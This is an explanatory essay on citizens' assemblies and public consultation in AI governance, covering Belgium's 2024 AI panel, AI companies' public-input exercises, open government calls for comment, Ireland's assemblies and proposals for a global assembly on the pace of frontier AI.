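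Organisers can make it easier to take part by paying the group's members and bringing the experts to them. Claudia Chwalisz, who runs the democracy organisation DemNext, told the podcast Denizen that members have different incentives from politicians. Members cannot be re-elected, so they don't have to pay for a campaign or think about the next election.

### Belgium's panel on AI

Most assemblies have between 30 and 200 members, according to *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026). Belgium held one on AI in early 2024, while it chaired the Council of the European Union. According to the presidency's report, *A Citizens’ View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024), the organisers posted 16,200 invitations to randomly chosen addresses and received 1,170 acceptances. From these they drew 60 people, balancing the group by region, language, age, sex, origin and social background. Members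 received €320 for three weekends, along with meals and childcare, and only three dropped out.

About 93% of the invitations were not accepted, and balancing the group by age or region cannot correct for every difference between people who accept and people who don't. The organisers sent half the letters to less advantaged people, yet 47% of the panel had studied beyond secondary school, compared with a target of 41%. Resigned people like Marcus may be especially likely to throw such a letter away.

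The organisers asked members what risks and opportunities AI brought, how it should develop in Europe, and what European governments and companies should focus on over the next five years. Members tried out 15 AI applications on the first weekend. They then questioned speakers from universities, business and government, and spent the last weekend finishing and voting on their text. It contained nine messages on subjects such as jobs, schools, deepfakes and global agreements. Members warned that monopolies held by a few companies could endanger democracy, and suggested that willing countries sign an AI agreement without waiting for the others, as some had done with landmines.

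In May, Belgium's prime minister thanked the panel's members and told them, "Now it is up to us to continue the work," according to FPS Foreign Affairs' *Citizen's panel on AI issues*. But European negotiators had agreed on the AI Act in December, before the panel first met. Maarten Demarsin, one of the organisers, told Democracy Technologies that the aim was not to replace legislators. The members asked for a proper follow-up and were surprised that the Belgian media had shown so little interest. Because hardly anyone has heard of the recommendations, a minister who forgets them loses few votes.

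### Who chooses the question?

Belgium's foreign ministry, FPS Foreign Affairs, chose the theme and ran the panel. In *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy*, Petit and Oleart (2026), who attended all three weekends, accuse the organisers of "citizenwashing", or using citizens to make an existing policy look as if the public had shaped it. In their account, the questions assumed that Europe would go on developing AI, so members had little chance to ask whether it should. Most of the more than 40 experts came from research, consulting and business, and none from trade unions or digital rights groups. When members became critical of AI, the organisers changed the speakers for the last weekend to "re-balance" the discussion.

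That change is hard to defend, but the panel's report is less friendly to the industry than the accusation suggests. It attacked monopolies and raised the possibility of a tax on robots. According to Press Club Brussels, members thought European policy had not done enough about the environment and deepfakes. The organisers apparently had more control over the topics of discussion than over the members' conclusions.

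Sponsors could reduce the problem by letting members change the question and letting developers and their critics each choose some of the speakers. The Cambridge board that reviewed DNA research in 1976 also heard both sides.

A sponsor outside government has less reason to defend government policy, but it cannot turn an assembly's recommendations into law. *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (EPFL AI Center, 2026) describes an assembly held by a Swiss technical university in November 2025, where 40 citizens produced 20 proposals. The centre also surveyed 734 residents of French-speaking Switzerland. *FARI participe à la quatrième Assemblée citoyenne pour le climat de Bruxelles* (Hannaert, 2026) reports that the Brussels regional government convened about 65 residents in autumn 2026 to recommend how it should manage a fair and sustainable digital transition.

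### What AI companies have asked the public

AI companies have run their own exercises, mostly without the long face-to-face meetings of an assembly. The political theorist Hélène Landemore reviews the main ones in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*. She promotes citizens' assemblies and advised OpenAI on its programme.

| Company | Who took part | Task | What the company did next |
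|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, with the Collective Intelligence Project (2023) | About 1,000 Americans | Propose and vote on principles for a chatbot | Trained an experimental model on the results and later adopted one principle, on disability rights |
| OpenAI (2023) | Ten teams, from nearly 1,000 applicants | Design ways for the public to influence AI | Formed a team to continue the work, and in 2025 revised some of its rules for models after a survey of about 1,000 people |
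| Meta (2023 and 2024) | More than 1,000 people each time | Discuss how chatbots should treat users and their data | Had not made the forums permanent by August 2026 |

Anthropic's experiment showed that public advice can change a model. The company trained one version on the public's principles and another on its own, and the public's version was less biased in some areas. But a small internal team wrote the new constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026, with advice from outside experts and Claude itself. The company had also used an AI interviewer to ask nearly 81,000 Claude users about their hopes for AI. Those users did not debate one another or vote, and people who avoid Claude could not take part.

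None of these exercises addressed whether a company should build a more powerful model. A company risks little by letting the public decide how politely a chatbot disagrees with people. It also chooses the participants and decides which of their answers to use, so in Mark Bovens's terms these exercises are consultation rather than accountability.

Landemore wants the companies to go further by using their chatbots to consult hundreds of millions of people on a global constitution for AI. The consultation would produce a first draft, which citizens' assemblies could change or replace after a round of online debates. She admits that chatbot users are not a fair sample of humanity and that models may distort what people tell them. She cites an investigation by The Economist in which the output of many of 25 leading models reflected more extreme values than those of the average person surveyed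 in 88 countries. The plan would also give the companies control of the first draft of rules meant to restrain them.

### Why open calls favour organised groups

Governments more often publish a proposal and invite anyone to comment. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) examines three such calls for comment on AI.

| Country | Subject | Time allowed | Comments received | Share from individuals |
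|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Responsible AI | Two months | 510 | 36% of those published |
| Colombia | A national plan for adopting AI | Nine days | 73 | About 1% |
| United States | Powerful models that anyone can download | Five weeks | 326 | 74% |

The American call drew about one comment for every million people. None of the three governments publicised its call widely, and Colombia's was so hard to follow that one respondent complained of trouble finding the draft plan. Colombia published the final plan six days after comments closed and said they had improved it, but Aaronson and Moreno found that its structure and content had not changed. The American report did not explain how comments had influenced it. Australia summarised the comments it received and, partly in response, set up a temporary group of experts. Aaronson and Moreno still concluded that no government had been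 truly responsive, which seems a little harsh on Australia.

Companies could afford to give better answers than individuals in the American consultation, though they did not outnumber them. The government asked nine main questions with 52 sub-questions, and most people answered only a few. Suppose a thorough reply takes $4,000 worth of work. A company with $10 million at stake will pay for it if there is more than a 0.04% chance that the reply changes the rule. A citizen with $200 at stake would lose money even if her reply were certain to succeed.

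Anyone can answer an open call, but those who do tend to be policy insiders who already know how to influence a government. Others write because they feel strongly about the subject. In the American consultation, for example, anonymous contributors strongly favoured open models. An official who counts the comments learns what these people think, but may learn very little about what Joan or Dana thinks.

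### When voters have the last word

Ireland had one of the best-known successes with a citizens' assembly. In 2016 and 2017, 99 citizens and a judge who chaired them spent five weekends considering the country's constitutional ban on abortion. Of the members who voted, 64% supported allowing abortion for any reason, though most of them wanted a time limit. A parliamentary committee then studied the recommendations, and the government called a referendum. In May 2018, 66.4% of voters chose to repeal the ban.

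The assembly's members and the voters answered different questions, so the similar percentages are weak evidence that the assembly mirrored the country. The assembly probably did more to change politicians' minds than voters'. In an exit poll for the broadcaster RTÉ, about three-quarters of voters said they had always known how they would vote. Politicians had avoided the subject for years, and the assembly gave them evidence that reform was less dangerous than they had feared.

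Irish voters were not indifferent to abortion, so this success is weak evidence that an assembly can make up for inattention. Voters also don't always agree with an assembly. In 2024, Irish voters rejected by large margins two constitutional amendments that grew out of another assembly's work on gender equality, although the government had changed some of the proposed wording. In British Columbia, Canada, an assembly of 160 citizens recommended a new voting system in 2004. The proposal won 57.7% of the vote in a referendum the following year, short of the 60% the government required.

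The philosopher Cristina Lafont objects to letting citizens' assemblies decide for everyone else. As Petit and Oleart explain, she thinks this asks the public to defer blindly to people it did not choose, and she writes that "empowering the few is hardly ever a way of empowering the many." An assembly of 60 people gives its members the time and debate they need to form a view, but millions of others get neither and may see no reason to trust the result. According to Democracy Technologies, similar criticism helped persuade Britain's Labour Party to drop a plan to use assemblies in government.

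A referendum answers Lafont's objection but brings back the problem of rational ignorance. Oregon has tried a compromise in which about 20 voters spend several days examining a ballot measure and write a page of findings for the official voters' pamphlet. A busy voter can read the page in a few minutes and is still free to disagree with it. Other American states that allow ballot measures could do the same for AI safety rules.

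Ireland has been slow to use an assembly for AI. A parliamentary committee recommended one in December 2025 (SCL, *Irish Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence publishes First Interim Report*) and again in June 2026. On 3 November, the committee's vice-chair, James Geoghegan, was still proposing it (The Irish Times, *Fine Gael considers ‘AI dividend tax credit’ for businesses*, 2026). In Britain, a petition called for an assembly on AI whose recommendations the government would have to enact. It closed in September 2025 with 85 signatures (Parallel Parliament, *Hold an urgent Citizens’ Assembly on AI and enact its recommendations*). An assembly is itself a collective good, so people have the usual reasons to leave the campaigning to others.

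### What an assembly on AI could decide

An assembly that is free to discuss anything about AI may never discuss its worst dangers. None of the Belgian panel's nine headings was about a catastrophe. *World citizen assembly about AI announcement*, a post on a forum for the effective altruism movement, predicts that AI safety would not come up by default in most assemblies outside a few countries. It compares this to a climate assembly in the early 1970s calling air pollution important and global warming a problem for later, a conclusion politicians could then have cited for decades. A sponsor can put catastrophe on the agenda, but then critics may reasonably ask who chose the speakers.

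The most ambitious proposal is a global assembly on how fast developers should make frontier AI more powerful. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), Landemore and the Taiwanese official Audrey Tang compare the AI race to a stag hunt, in which all the hunters would rather catch a stag together, but each settles for a hare if he doubts that the others will stay at their posts. On this view, developers and governments would slow down if they could trust one another. Landemore and Tang want both outside checks and a witness that every side believes, and propose an assembly independent of companies and governments.

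A citizens' assembly can help rivals slow down only if they all prefer a shared slowdown to winning the race. If one developer or government would rather win, reassurance that the others will slow down will not stop it. An assembly cannot inspect a data centre itself, so it would need expert inspectors whom both the US and Chinese governments allowed in. It would also be hard to select members fairly in a country whose government punishes dissent.

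A national assembly could start with a narrower question about values, which ordinary people are better placed to answer than technical questions. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* suggests setting limits in advance on what officials may do in an emergency, and reviewing afterwards whether they acted legitimately. No such public limits existed when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users in June 2026. An assembly could have decided beforehand how serious a danger must be to justify such an order, and how soon officials must explain it. Legislators would still have to write those limits into law before anyone could enforce them.
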